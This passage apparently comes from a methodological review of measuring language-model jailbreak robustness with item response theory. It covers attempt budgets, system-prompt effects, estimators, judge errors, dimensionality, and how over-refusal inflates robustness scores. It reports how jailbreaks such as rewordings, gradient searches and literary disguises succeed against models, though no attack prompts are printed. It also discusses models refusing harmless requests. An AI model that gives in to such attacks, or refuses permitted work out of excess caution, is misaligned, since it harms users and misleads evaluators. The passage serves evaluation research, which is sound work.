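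This double logarithm is the complementary log-log link, an alternative to the log-odds for converting probabilities into positions on a scale. If a tester uses it in the statistical model, so that log(−log P(resist)) = b − θ, then allowing K attempts instead of one changes b to b + log K. For example, ten attempts add 2.30 for every model and item.

The logistic link has no such constant. The odds that at least one of K attempts succeeds are (1 − q^K)/q^K, and the odds for one attempt are (1 − q)/q. Dividing the first expression by the second and taking the logarithm gives the increase in log-odds:

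log(1 + 1/q + 1/q² + … + 1/q^(K−1))

The sum has K terms, each at least 1, so the increase is at least log K. It is close to log K only when success is rare.

| Success in one attempt | Success in ten attempts | Increase in log-odds | Increase in complementary log-log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.31 | 2.30 |
| 10% | 65% | 2.82 | 2.30 |
| 50% | 99.9% | 6.93 | 2.30 |

If single attempts follow the Rasch model, ten-attempt items do not, because the gap between two models over ten attempts depends on the attack. Models A (θ = 1) and B (θ = 0) from the earlier example are one logit apart on a single attempt. Over ten attempts with an attack at b = 1, the gap grows to 6.2 logits, although the attack almost always succeeds against both models. With a much weaker attack at b = −4, it grows to only 1.05 logits.

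Testers can deal with this and keep the logistic link by applying the Rasch model to single attempts and using σ(θ − b)^K as the chance of resisting K of them. Switching links would make the budget a simple additive term, but the number of attacks resisted would no longer contain all the information about θ, as it does in the Rasch model.

Both solutions depend on independence, which fails in several common situations. At temperature zero a model mostly repeats itself, so resending a prompt adds very little. (It adds slightly more than nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that 6.3% of responses changed on a rerun with identical prompts, because small numerical differences tipped the choice between nearly tied words.)

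Attempts can also be correlated. Suppose one rewording in ten always works and the rest never do. At least one of ten different rewordings will then succeed 65% of the time, but ten responses to one randomly chosen rewording will include a success only 10% of the time. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) models the number of rewordings and the number of responses to each separately. For a single goal, only the number of rewordings always adds exactly its logarithm.

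An adaptive attacker also breaks the rule. Its chance of success changes as it learns from refusals, so K × (−log q) becomes a sum of different terms, one for each attempt. Averages over unequal goals don't follow the rule either. In the earlier example, where ten attempts raised the average from 10% to about 45%, the increase on the complementary log-log scale is 1.72 instead of 2.30.

### Measuring effort in computation

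Counting attempts ignores how much computation each one takes, and one step of a gradient-based search can take far more than sending a ready-made template. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the attacker's effort in floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. They ran three attacks on ten models for up to ten steps and recorded the average computation needed to succeed on half the goals. Against a base model without safety training, all three attacks achieved every goal within ten steps, but the gradient-based attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the templates to achieve half of them.

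Measuring the computation an attack needs puts very different attacks on one axis, which log K cannot do. But that computation also depends on the target's size. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation on the largest Qwen2.5 model in the study as on the smallest. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and the computation per step is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so most of the increase comes from running a larger model. The largest model was also somewhat more robust, since the attack succeeded within ten steps 73% of the time, compared with 99% for the smallest.

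The measure is also infinite when an attack never reaches half the goals, as with the gradient-based attack on the original Qwen3-4B, which stopped at 36%. An IRT fit can still use that attack's successes and failures. Measuring computation also doesn't remove the interaction between attack and model. Under the rewriting attack, the original Qwen3-4B was more robust at low budgets, but the safety-trained version was more robust at higher ones. Their curves therefore cross, which can't happen if the same amount is added to b for both models as the budget grows.

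### The respondent is a configuration

What counts as one model also needs careful definition, because changing the system prompt can change an attack's success rate. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, kept the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. They tried 15 ordinary role prompts that users had shared online, such as ones for a translator or a maths teacher. One attack succeeded 14% of the time by default, but its success rate with these prompts ranged from 4% for a performance engineer to 64% for a philosophy tutor. In another test, a prompt describing a conscientious personality raised one attack's success rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%.

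The robustness score θ describes the whole model configuration, not just the model. A sensible way to separate the configuration from the attack is by who controls each setting. A system prompt that the operator writes is part of the configuration, but one that the attacker can write is part of the attack.

A role's effect depends on the attack, so testers can't measure a model once and add a fixed correction for each role. The personality prompt that added 56 points for one attack on Llama-2-7B added 4 for another and none for a third. The prompt's wording also matters. A prompt for an agreeable personality gave a success rate of 6% on Llama-2-13B, while ten paraphrases of it averaged 18%. These were older open-weight models, and the main tests used only 50 requests, so the exact sizes may not carry over to current systems. Still, the largest shifts are far too big to be rounding or sampling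 error, so testers need to record the full system prompt to know what a score measures.

A model's name doesn't identify the rest of the configuration either. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that response patterns can reveal when a provider has substituted or changed the model behind an API, the interface customers use to access it. Chang and colleagues used a model's results on 50 random prompts to identify which of 75 training runs it came from, and were right 98% of the time. A tester who records only a product name may unknowingly combine the responses of two models into one score.

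## Estimating the scale from few models and rare successes

To put models and attacks on one scale, a tester starts with a table of verdicts that has a row for each model configuration and a column for each attack item. Each cell holds a 1 for a safe response or a 0 for an unsafe one. The tester must estimate every θ and b, and in the 2PL every a, from this table.

Educational testers usually have thousands of pupils and a few dozen questions, whereas jailbreak tables have far more items than models. AIMS's *JailbreakBench* results cover 2,001 items and only ten subjects. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assembled 192 models, but still had more than 5,000 items. On many safety benchmarks, most cells are also 1s because current models resist most attacks.

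### Three ways to fit the equation

All the main methods use the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed table for given values of θ and b. Each cell contributes a factor of P(resist) if the model resisted and 1 − P(resist) if it didn't, and the likelihood is the product of these factors.

Joint maximum likelihood looks for the values of θ and b that make the table most probable. For the Rasch model, these are the values at which every model's expected number of resisted attacks equals its actual number, and every attack's expected number of resisting models does too. A program can find them by alternating:

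1. Guess the difficulties.
2. Holding them fixed, find the θ for each model that matches its count.
3. Holding those fixed, find the b for each attack that matches its count.
4. Shift the scale so that its zero stays in place, and repeat steps 2 to 4 until the values settle.

Takayama and Shimizu (2026) use a similar scheme for the 2PL in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*. With the 2PL, the scheme can converge to a solution that isn't the best overall.

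Joint maximum likelihood assumes nothing about the population of models, which helps because nobody drew the models at random, but it is biased when the panel is small. Suppose the panel has two models, A and B, with a true gap of d logits. Attacks that both models resist, or that succeed against both, provide no information about the gap. For an attack that only one of them resists, the method places b halfway between the two models, so the fitted chance that A resists it is σ(d̂/2), where d̂ is the estimated gap. Under the Rasch model, the true chance for such an attack is σ(d). Matching the two gives d̂ = 2d, so the method doubles the gap however many attacks the tester runs. With N models, the gap is inflated by a factor of roughly N/(N − 1), or about 11% for a panel of ten. Conditional maximum likelihood avoids this bias by using only which models resist each attack, given how many do,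 but it requires the Rasch model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026), a study of AI agents, rejected joint estimation because it is fragile when the table is unbalanced.

Marginal maximum likelihood treats the models as draws from a population, usually a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It averages over the possible values of θ, so that only the item parameters remain to estimate. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, set out the usual algorithm for the Rasch model:

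1. Set every b to zero and choose a grid of possible robustness values, each weighted according to the normal distribution.
2. For each model, work out how probable its responses would be at each grid value and multiply by the weight. After rescaling, this gives the probability that the model sits at each value.
3. For each attack, adjust b until the expected number of models that resist it, given those probabilities, equals the observed number.
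4. Recentre the scale and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Each model then gets a θ from its own responses and the finished item parameters.

Assuming a normally distributed population is questionable for language models, which come in clusters from a few developers. The grid can also be too coarse for long suites. The textbook's worked example uses 21 values, about 0.7 logits apart near the centre. With a thousand well-matched attacks, the standard error of a model's estimated position is about 0.06 logits, so two models 0.3 logits apart could end up on the same grid value even though the data could distinguish them. Long suites need a finer grid, or one that adapts to each model.

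Bayesian estimation adds priors for both the items and the models. A prior is a distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone sees the data. Truong and Koyejo list common choices: a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 for θ, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 to 2 for b, and a log-normal distribution, which allows only positive values, for a. The posterior is proportional to the likelihood times the priors. The summary of the posterior that takes the least computation is its peak, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) instead draws many samples from the posterior. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, which is faster but tends to understate the uncertainty.

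In an extreme case, *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), an analysis of a knowledge test with 14,042 questions, discarded the estimates from one of its fits. The fit produced intervals about ten times narrower than more robust standard errors implied, and running it for longer reversed the sign of two of the nine effects of interest. Part of the problem was that the equation had too many free parameters for the data to determine.

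A Bayesian tester doesn't have to assume that the population of models is normally distributed, or can at least estimate its spread from the data, as *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* did. But ten models are too few to tell us much about the population's shape, so the results still depend heavily on the distribution the tester chooses.

### Attacks that every model resists

Maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty for an attack that every model in the panel resists, because lowering b always makes the results more probable. If every model fails, b rises without limit instead. A model that resists every attack has no finite θ for the same reason. The 2PL has a further problem when all the models above some level of robustness resist an attack and all those below it fail. As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain, a steeper curve always fits such an item better, so the estimate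 of a grows without limit.

These cases are common in small panels. If an attack succeeds 5% of the time against each model and is tried once on each of ten models, there is a 60% chance (0.95^10) that all of them resist. With 192 models, that would almost never happen.

Testers often drop items that have the same result for every model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed these along with unanswered items, which left 5,067 of 5,255. Dropping items with uniform results does little harm to comparisons within the panel, because those items can't separate the models. It does more harm to a bank of attacks that testers want to reuse. They would need the attacks that beat the whole panel to measure more robust models later, and an attack that the whole panel resisted might still work on a less robust model.

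According to *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026), standard software can fail on items whose responses are nearly constant across models and on pairs of items with nearly identical response patterns. Applying one jailbreak template to two similar requests could easily produce such a pair.

Finite difficulty estimates can still be very imprecise. If the models' robustness is known, the standard error of b in the Rasch model is 1/√ΣP(1 − P), where P is a model's probability of resisting and the sum runs over the N models. The standard error is smallest, at 2/√N, when every model has an even chance of resisting.

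| Models in the panel | Standard error of b, attack resisted 50% of the time | Standard error of b, attack resisted 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.45 |
| 192 | 0.14 | 0.33 |

Running more attacks does little to improve the estimates of the item parameters a and b. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* found that adding items mainly improved the estimates of ability, while adding models mainly improved those of a and b. Takayama and Shimizu found that the error in the item parameters falls with the square root of the number of models, so halving it takes four times as many models.

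Sun and colleagues are more optimistic about small panels. They refitted their 12-model calibrations 12 times, leaving out a different model each time, and concluded from the correlations that the difficulties were stable. But each refit shared 11 models with the full fit, so while the check shows that no single model dominated the results, it is much weaker evidence of how much the difficulties would change with 12 different models.

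### Precision near the ceiling

The same reasoning applies to estimating a model's robustness, θ. If the item parameters are known, the standard error of θ is 1/√(Σa²P(1 − P)), where the sum now runs over the attacks. If a model faces 100 Rasch items with b = θ, each contributes 0.25 to the sum, which gives a total of 25 and a standard error of 0.2 logits. If the 100 attacks are instead four logits easier to resist, the model resists each one 98.2% of the time. Each contributes only 0.018, and the standard error rises to about 0.75. Reducing it to 0.2 would take about 1,400 of these weaker attacks.

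When failures are rare, the standard error is roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. The model in this example should fail about 1.8 times in 100 attacks. There is a 16% chance that it resists all 100, in which case it has no finite maximum likelihood estimate.

When a model resists every attack, a prior makes the estimate of θ finite but also largely determines it. Suppose a model resists all 100 attacks, each with b = 0. The MAP estimate of θ is 3.4 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1, and 4.5 if the standard deviation is 2. The choice of prior matters much less for a model that resists 80 of the 100, where the estimates are 1.31 and 1.37.

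This matters for a result by Spagliardi and colleagues, who fitted the 2PL to a benchmark of 1,000 red-team prompts. Of their 77 models, 67 gave safe responses more than 95% of the time, yet the MAP estimates of θ for those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that IRT can distinguish models with similar raw scores. They give the example of scores of 0.957 and 0.999, which can be nearly five units apart in θ.

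On 1,000 prompts, scores of 95.7% and 99.9% correspond to 43 unsafe responses and one. That difference is too large to be luck, but it is already visible in the raw scores. The logit scale stretches it to 3.8 logits, whereas the same 4.2-point increase starting from 50% is only 0.17 logits.

The safer model's position is also very uncertain. If all the prompts were equally difficult and had a discrimination of 1, the standard error would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 failures and 1.0 for the model with one, and one more unsafe response would lower the safer model's maximum likelihood estimate by 0.7. (The real prompts differ, so these figures are only a guide.) The data can therefore separate the two ends of the range, but they probably can't reliably rank models with one, two and three failures. The 67 models all had between 0 and 49 failures, so some must have had the same number.

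The 2PL also uses which prompts a model failed, which may add real information. But it depends on discriminations estimated from 77 models, most of which rarely fail. The tester can check the ranking by scoring the models separately on two random halves of the prompts and seeing whether the order of the 67 holds. If it doesn't, the tester needs stronger attacks, because no estimator can recover information that the responses don't contain.

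### When the estimators break down

Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest test of the software in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* They took item parameters and ability distributions from six language-model benchmarks and simulated results under three IRT equations, so they knew the true values. They compared marginal maximum likelihood, MCMC, variational inference and a neural-network estimator across 18,000 conditions. The classical estimators could become infeasible on large benchmarks. The scalable ones could give unreliable item parameters and rankings when there were few models or their abilities were not normally distributed.

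Jailbreak tables tend to have two problems. They cover thousands of attacks but only a few dozen models, and those models fall into clusters. The choice of fitting program can also matter. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* found that py-irt, a Python package for item response theory (IRT), was substantially less accurate than the other methods in its simulations. Before trusting a fit, a tester can simulate a table with the same number of attacks and similarly clustered models, then check whether the program recovers the values that generated it.

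### Priors, repeats and fractional responses

The easiest remedy is to use priors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a log-normal prior on each item's discrimination and a normal prior on its intercept, −ab. With these priors, AdvBench's top 25 items kept 68% of their discrimination from one half of the panel to the other, up from 28% without them.

The loss between halves comes from selection. The 25 highest estimates are high partly because the items discriminate well and partly by chance, and the chance part doesn't carry over to other models. This loss greatly affects short tests built from such items, because information depends on the square of the discrimination, a. An item that keeps 68% of its discrimination provides about 46% of the expected information, and one that keeps 28% provides about 8%. The priors remove much of the exaggeration, but a short test can still be far less precise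 than its calibration suggests. Calibrating on the full panel should do somewhat better than calibrating on half of it.

Repeated generations reduce a different source of noise. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected ten responses to each of 3,150 jailbreak prompts from 61 model configurations, about 1.9 million in all. They chose ten after simulating results in which a single trait determined every model's chance of resisting. In those simulations, the first principal component, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation, explained only 24% of the variance with one response per prompt from each model. It explained 73% with ten responses and more than 85% with 30. Simple averaging would produce about the same increase. If 24% of the variance is signal and averaging divides the noise variance by the number of responses,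 the signal's share should rise to 76% with ten responses and 90% with 30.

Repeated attempts also make it possible to estimate a finite difficulty for some items that would otherwise lack one. The attack that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing against all ten models if each is tried once. If each model is tried ten times, the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 0.6%.

But repeating an attack on the same models doesn't add respondents, as Takayama and Shimizu point out. If an attack's difficulty varies from model to model with a standard deviation of one logit, an estimate of its average difficulty from ten models has a standard error of at least about 0.32 logits, however often each model responds. Treating variants of one model as separate respondents has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues ran each model at four sampling settings, and their 61 configurations came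 from only 16 base models. They also fitted the base models alone as a check.

Fractional-response models get more information from each respondent. For multiple-choice questions, Takayama and Shimizu's 2PL fit can use the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, where available, in place of a 1 or 0. The method doesn't need the full distribution of these probabilities, but their average must follow the same curve as the binary responses. In one simulation that started with 100 respondents with binary responses, adding 50 with probabilities reduced the error in the item parameters slightly more than adding another 100 with binary responses. The size of this advantage depends on how noisy the probabilities are, which the researchers had to assume. But when they started with 100 respondents with probabilities, adding some with binary responses initially made the item estimates worse,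 because the fit gave the noisier binary responses equal weight.

A jailbreak prompt has no single correct answer whose probability can be read from the model, so the closest equivalent is the share of repeated responses that the judge scores as safe. Ordinary IRT software can treat this as a count of safe responses out of the total. The judge's probability that a response is harmful is a poor substitute because it reflects uncertainty about that one response, not how often the model would give an unsafe one.

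Fractions and single verdicts can also differ systematically. For 22 models that appeared on two leaderboards, Takayama and Shimizu found that ability estimates tended to be higher when based on binary results than on probabilities. Much of the difference in average scores disappeared when they scored each model only on whether its most probable answer was correct. Jailbreak testers could have the same problem if they combine sampled responses with responses at temperature zero. A model that resists an attack in 60% of sampled responses may resist it every time at temperature zero.

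### Errors by the judge

All of these methods take the judge's verdicts as correct. Suppose the judge calls a share f of safe responses unsafe and a share m of unsafe responses safe. The probability of a safe verdict is then

P(safe verdict) = m + (1 − f − m) × P(resist)

The curve now runs from m to 1 − f instead of from 0 to 1, and its slope is multiplied everywhere by 1 − f − m. A 2PL fit will therefore tend to underestimate discrimination. The curve also crosses 50% at a different point, which biases the estimate of b.

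Two studies give error rates for common judges. Park and colleagues compared GPT-4 and a keyword rule with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested a dedicated classifier and three general language models on 596 human-labeled responses. It reports precision (the share of unsafe verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe responses that the judge labels unsafe), and f and m can be calculated from these.

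| Judge | f | m | Range of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Park and colleagues) | 4.8% | 13.2% | 13% to 95% |
| Keyword rule (Park and colleagues) | 53.2% | 13.2% | 13% to 47% |
| HarmBench classifier (Gao) | 16% | 2.6% | 3% to 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (Gao) | 0.9% | 82.6% | 83% to 99% |

For an attack with a discrimination of 1, GPT-4's errors would make b about 0.2 logits too low, and those of the HarmBench classifier would make it about 0.3 too high. The other two judges are much worse. With the keyword rule, even a model that resists every attack gets safe verdicts less than half the time, so b, the point where a model resists half the time, doesn't exist on the observed curve. With Qwen2.5-7B the curve never falls to 50% and every attack looks weak. (Gao didn't tune the instructions for the general models, so better wording might have improved their recall of 6% to 65%.)

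False alarms distort comparisons most when the models are robust. Two models that resist 99% and 99.9% of attacks of equal difficulty are 2.3 logits apart. A judge with GPT-4's error rates would label their responses safe 94.4% and 95.1% of the time, which would shrink the gap to 0.15 logits. In the benchmark where one model had a single unsafe response in 1,000, a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be expected to label about one safe response unsafe.

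Changing the judge can shift a model's position on the scale more than most changes to the model would. When Biroli had two judges grade the same 12 million responses from one small model, one labeled 4.4% unsafe and the other 0.3%, a difference of 2.7 logits. Collecting more responses would make each judge's biased estimate look more precise without reducing a discrepancy like this.

Gao recommends multiplying the attack success rate by the judge's precision, which is 0.835 for the HarmBench classifier. But precision depends on how many of the responses are unsafe, and in Gao's sample 45% were. If a robust model gives unsafe responses 1% of the time, the classifier would report about 16.8%, and multiplying by 0.835 would give 14%. A correction long used for imperfect medical tests works better:

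true rate = (observed rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

This gives 1% if f is exactly right. But Gao's sample contains only 326 safe responses, so the estimate of f has a standard error of about two percentage points, twice the rate the tester wants to measure. Correcting for the judge's errors can remove the bias, but estimates made with this classifier would still be too imprecise for very robust models.

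Testers can apply the same correction within IRT by adding m as a floor and 1 − f as a ceiling to each item's curve. Human labels are a better source for both values than the table of verdicts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a floor and a ceiling for each item, the extra parameters didn't improve AIC on any of their eight benchmarks.

Even with good labels, this only works if the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model and attack. High overall agreement with humans doesn't guarantee this. Zhang and colleagues had two people check 300 responses, and their safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched the judge's 93.2% to 96.6% of the time. They therefore disagreed with the judge on about 3% to 7% of responses, which is more than the 2% to 3% attack success rates of the safest configurations in the study. If the judge marked one developer's style of refusal as unsafe slightly more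 often, the error could be as large as the real differences between those models.

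## Whether jailbreak robustness is one trait

The equations above give each model configuration a single robustness score, θ. But one model may reliably refuse translated requests yet comply with requests framed as fiction, while another does the reverse. If models differ in several such ways, a single score combines them, and the weight each one gets depends on the suite.

### What a single score assumes

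A test is unidimensional if one trait accounts for all the systematic differences in how models respond to its items. A closely related condition is local independence. Among models with the same θ, the result on one attack must carry no information about the result on another:

P(resist both | θ) = P(resist the first | θ) × P(resist the second | θ)

The likelihood in the previous section multiplies the probabilities of single responses, which is valid only under this condition. A second trait violates it. For example, if models of equal θ differ in how well they recognize harmful requests presented as fiction, those that resist one fictional attack will tend to resist the next. Near-duplicate prompts also violate the condition and make a test look more precise than it is. If the results of 20 prompts still correlate at 0.2 after allowing for θ, they provide only about as much information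 as four independent prompts, since 20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2.

To see how a second trait distorts a comparison, suppose resistance to fictional attacks and resistance to translated attacks are separate traits, and every attack has b = 0. Model A scores 2 on fiction and 0 on translation, so it resists 88% of the fictional attacks and 50% of the translated ones. Model B scores 1 on both traits and resists 73% of each. A tester who assumes a single trait gets these results:

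| Suite | A resists | A's θ | B resists | B's θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 fictional, 20 translated | 80% | 1.42 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 20 fictional, 80 translated | 58% | 0.31 | 73% | 1.00 |

Model A is ahead in one suite and behind in the other, although neither model has changed. Adding more attacks in the same proportions would only make each result look more certain. A tester who always used the 80:20 mix would measure a stable blend of the two traits, which may be good enough for some purposes.

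### Eight benchmarks, two or three factors

In August 2026, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues published the largest study of this question so far. It uses the 2PL fits described earlier, which gave each model a separate score on each of eight safety benchmarks. Each model answered each item once, at temperature zero, and each benchmark's prescribed judge scored the responses. The researchers then ran a factor analysis on the 134 of 192 models that had a valid verdict on every item. Factor analysis looks for a few hidden variables that could produce the correlations among the scores.

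One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The researchers named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
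| AHB | Refusing disguised harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String matching | Contextual harm |
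| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health | String matching | Contextual harm |

The evidence for a second factor is much stronger than for a third. A common fit index, which by convention should be at least 0.95, was 0.88 with two factors and 0.97 with three. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, gave three factors in one version and two in another. The researchers also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the 5,055 items that still varied among these 134 models, and tested the fits on models they had left out. The second trait improved the log-likelihood by 14,718, the third by 6,794 and the fourth by 2,286, but BIC was best with two traits. The researchers regard "at least two" traits as the firm conclusion.

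The factors' names are less certain than the number of factors. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues based the names on which benchmarks grouped together, and write that they need more validation. For example, Do-Not-Answer consists of requests that a model should refuse, yet it fell under truthfulness. The benchmarks also don't divide as cleanly as the table suggests, since scores on AHB and TruthfulQA correlated at −0.56 although the factors they belong to were almost uncorrelated (0.01).

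### One dominant factor on MultiJail

Three months earlier, Zhang and colleagues had concluded that safety is mainly one trait. They analysed the safe and unsafe responses of their 61 configurations to MultiJail, the prompt set from the previous section, which covers 18 categories of harm. The strongest pattern in the data accounted for 7.37 times as much variation as the next strongest (the ratio of the first two eigenvalues). By a common rule of thumb, a ratio above 3 is enough to treat the data as reflecting a single trait. On another prompt set, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, which they call borderline. For the eight benchmarks, the first factor accounted for 47% of the variation and the second added 22 percentage points, so a rough equivalent of the ratio is about 2.1.

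Zhang and colleagues also checked local independence using Yen's Q3, the correlation between two prompts' results after subtracting what the fitted equation predicts. Q3 averaged 0.027 for pairs of prompts in the same harm category and 0.004 for pairs in different categories, far below the usual warning level of 0.2. This is good evidence that a harm category such as fraud doesn't need its own θ, though a few pairs could be strongly dependent without raising the average much.

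The choice of models may have strengthened the dominant factor. Of the 61 configurations, 16 were from the Grok family, where attack success rates reached 28.1%. No configuration outside that family exceeded 11.8%. When one group of models fails on many prompts that the others resist, results on those prompts are correlated, whatever the reason for the failures. Repeating the factor analysis without Grok would show how much of the ratio depends on this contrast.

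Zhang and colleagues interpret their result as a sign that models refuse different harms through a shared mechanism, and cite work that traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activations. But *Minionese*, a 2026 study of multilingual safety, reports that later research found many directions that can control refusal. It also reports that another group found that recognising harm and refusing are separable, so a jailbroken model may still detect that a request is harmful. Factor analysis describes differences between models, which need not match their internal mechanisms. If models had separate mechanisms for refusing fraud and weapons requests, but developers always trained both equally hard, the analysis would still find one factor.

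### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what the researchers included. MultiJail contains requests that its creators considered harmful, while the eight benchmarks also cover harmless requests and factual questions, and there was little reason to expect one trait to explain results on all of these. The studies agree more closely on harmful requests alone, since scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but the average correlation within a group of five harm benchmarks was only 0.57.

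The judges may explain part of the rest. The two benchmarks that form the contextual-harm factor are also the only two in the table above that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. Models that word their refusals in unusual ways could get misleading scores on both, which would make the scores correlate even if the benchmarks had nothing else in common. This is an inference from the table, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't test it. But the name "contextual harm" is an awkward fit for AdvBench, a list of openly harmful requests. It isn't an obvious fit for Health-ORSC either, which Zhang, Huang and colleagues designed to measure over-refusal and safe, partial help with borderline health questions (*Health-ORSC-Bench*, 2026).

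There is also evidence against this explanation. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) scored 79 models both by matching refusal phrases and with a language model, and the two sets of attack success rates correlated at 0.86. String matching therefore ranks models much as a better judge does, at least on the attacks in that paper. Rescoring the AdvBench responses with HarmBench's judge and repeating the factor analysis would settle the matter. If AdvBench then fell on the same factor as HarmBench, the third factor would largely be a product of the judge. The choice of judge can't easily explain the second factor, because TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer use different judges.

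Neither study varied the attack method much, which matters more for jailbreak testing. MultiJail varies the topic and language of fairly plain requests, and only one of the eight benchmarks, AHB, consists of disguised ones. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests in literary and scholarly styles, which raised the average attack success rate across 31 models from 3.84% to about 55%. AHB still fell under the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, so models that are strict about plain requests also tend to be strict about disguised ones.

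The disguise didn't weaken all models equally, though. It raised the rate by 14 percentage points for Anthropic's models, to 16.7%, and by 72.5 points for Moonshot's. These are shifts of about 2 logits for Anthropic and at least 3.7 for Moonshot, both approximate because they come from averages over many prompts. The Rasch model predicts the same shift for every model. The 2PL could fit the difference without a second trait if disguised prompts discriminate more sharply.

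Reversals are harder to reconcile with one trait. In the experiments described earlier, extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more robust to one attack and less robust to another, and small models with almost equal average robustness had different weaknesses. In a related setting, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that three principal components explained 89% of the variation in the success of 11 attacks on 65 model checkpoints. These results suggest that a suite of varied attacks measures more than one trait, though probably far fewer traits than attacks.

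### Robustness and caution

OR-Bench-Hard checks for the problem mentioned earlier, that a model can earn a high θ by refusing anything sensitive. It is a subset of about 1,000 especially difficult prompts from the 80,000 that *OR-Bench* (2024) introduced to measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. In the eight-benchmark study, scores on it correlated at −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, meaning that models that refused more harmful requests usually also refused more harmless ones.

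To interpret this correlation, suppose a model's log-odds of refusing are c + d/2 for harmful requests and c − d/2 for harmless requests that look harmful. Here c is the model's caution, or general readiness to refuse, and d is its discernment, or how well it tells the two kinds of request apart.

| | Refuses harmful | Refuses harmless | Caution (c) | Discernment (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95% | 50% | 1.5 | 2.9 |
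| Model D | 88% | 5% | −0.5 | 4.9 |

A test with only harmful requests measures c + d/2 and ranks C above D. Most users would probably prefer D, which is much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

The log-odds of the right response are c + d/2 on harmful requests and d/2 − c on harmless ones. Across a group of models, the covariance of these two quantities is

var(d)/4 − var(c)

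so the correlation is negative when models differ enough in caution compared with discernment. If both scores have the same spread and correlate at r, caution accounts for a share (1 − r)/2 of their combined variance. For correlations of −0.67 to −0.77, that is about 84% to 89%. The calculation ignores measurement noise, but it suggests that θ on a set of plain harmful requests mostly reflects how readily a model refuses.

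Defences can raise θ in the same way. Helm and colleagues put an example of a refused attack before each prompt, choosing the example that worked best for each model. The models then answered 47% of harmless requests, down from 68%, according to the language-model judge. Attack success on held-out attacks fell by about as much as unnecessary refusals rose. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a possible reason. In three models, removing a single safety-related direction from the activations eliminated nearly all over-refusal, and also nearly all refusals on some sets of harmful prompts.

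The trade-off isn't universal. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful instructions and paired harmless ones, and found almost no correlation between the rates of violation and over-refusal (−0.099). Most of the models refused fewer than 10% of the harmless instructions, so those instructions may have been too easy to reveal differences in caution. OR-Bench-Hard uses prompts close to the boundary, where differences in caution have the largest effect. A trade-off can also appear by chance in a small sample. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of −0.64 between resisting harmful tasks and recognising harmless records of agents' actions in seven models, but +0.02 in 18. The correlations from the eight benchmarks are based on 134 models, so chance is a much less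 likely explanation for them.

θ also partly measures caution when a jailbreak suite includes harmless prompts by mistake. Zhang and colleagues had a language model rate the 315 English prompts in MultiJail, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. A model that refused all 45 would get a higher robustness score for being unhelpful.

A high θ therefore can't be called robustness in the ordinary sense without a second measurement. In Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, Wang and colleagues keep a separate pool of items for over-refusal because they regard its triggers as distinct from jailbreak techniques. *RefusalBench* (2026), which mainly tests refusals of biological research questions, has a control set of 15 prompts that a well-aligned model should refuse at least 95% of the time.

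Another approach is to change the equation. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that ordinary IRT treats more of a trait as always better, which doesn't suit tendencies that can be excessive. They give each item a lower and an upper limit:

P(good response) = A × σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ))

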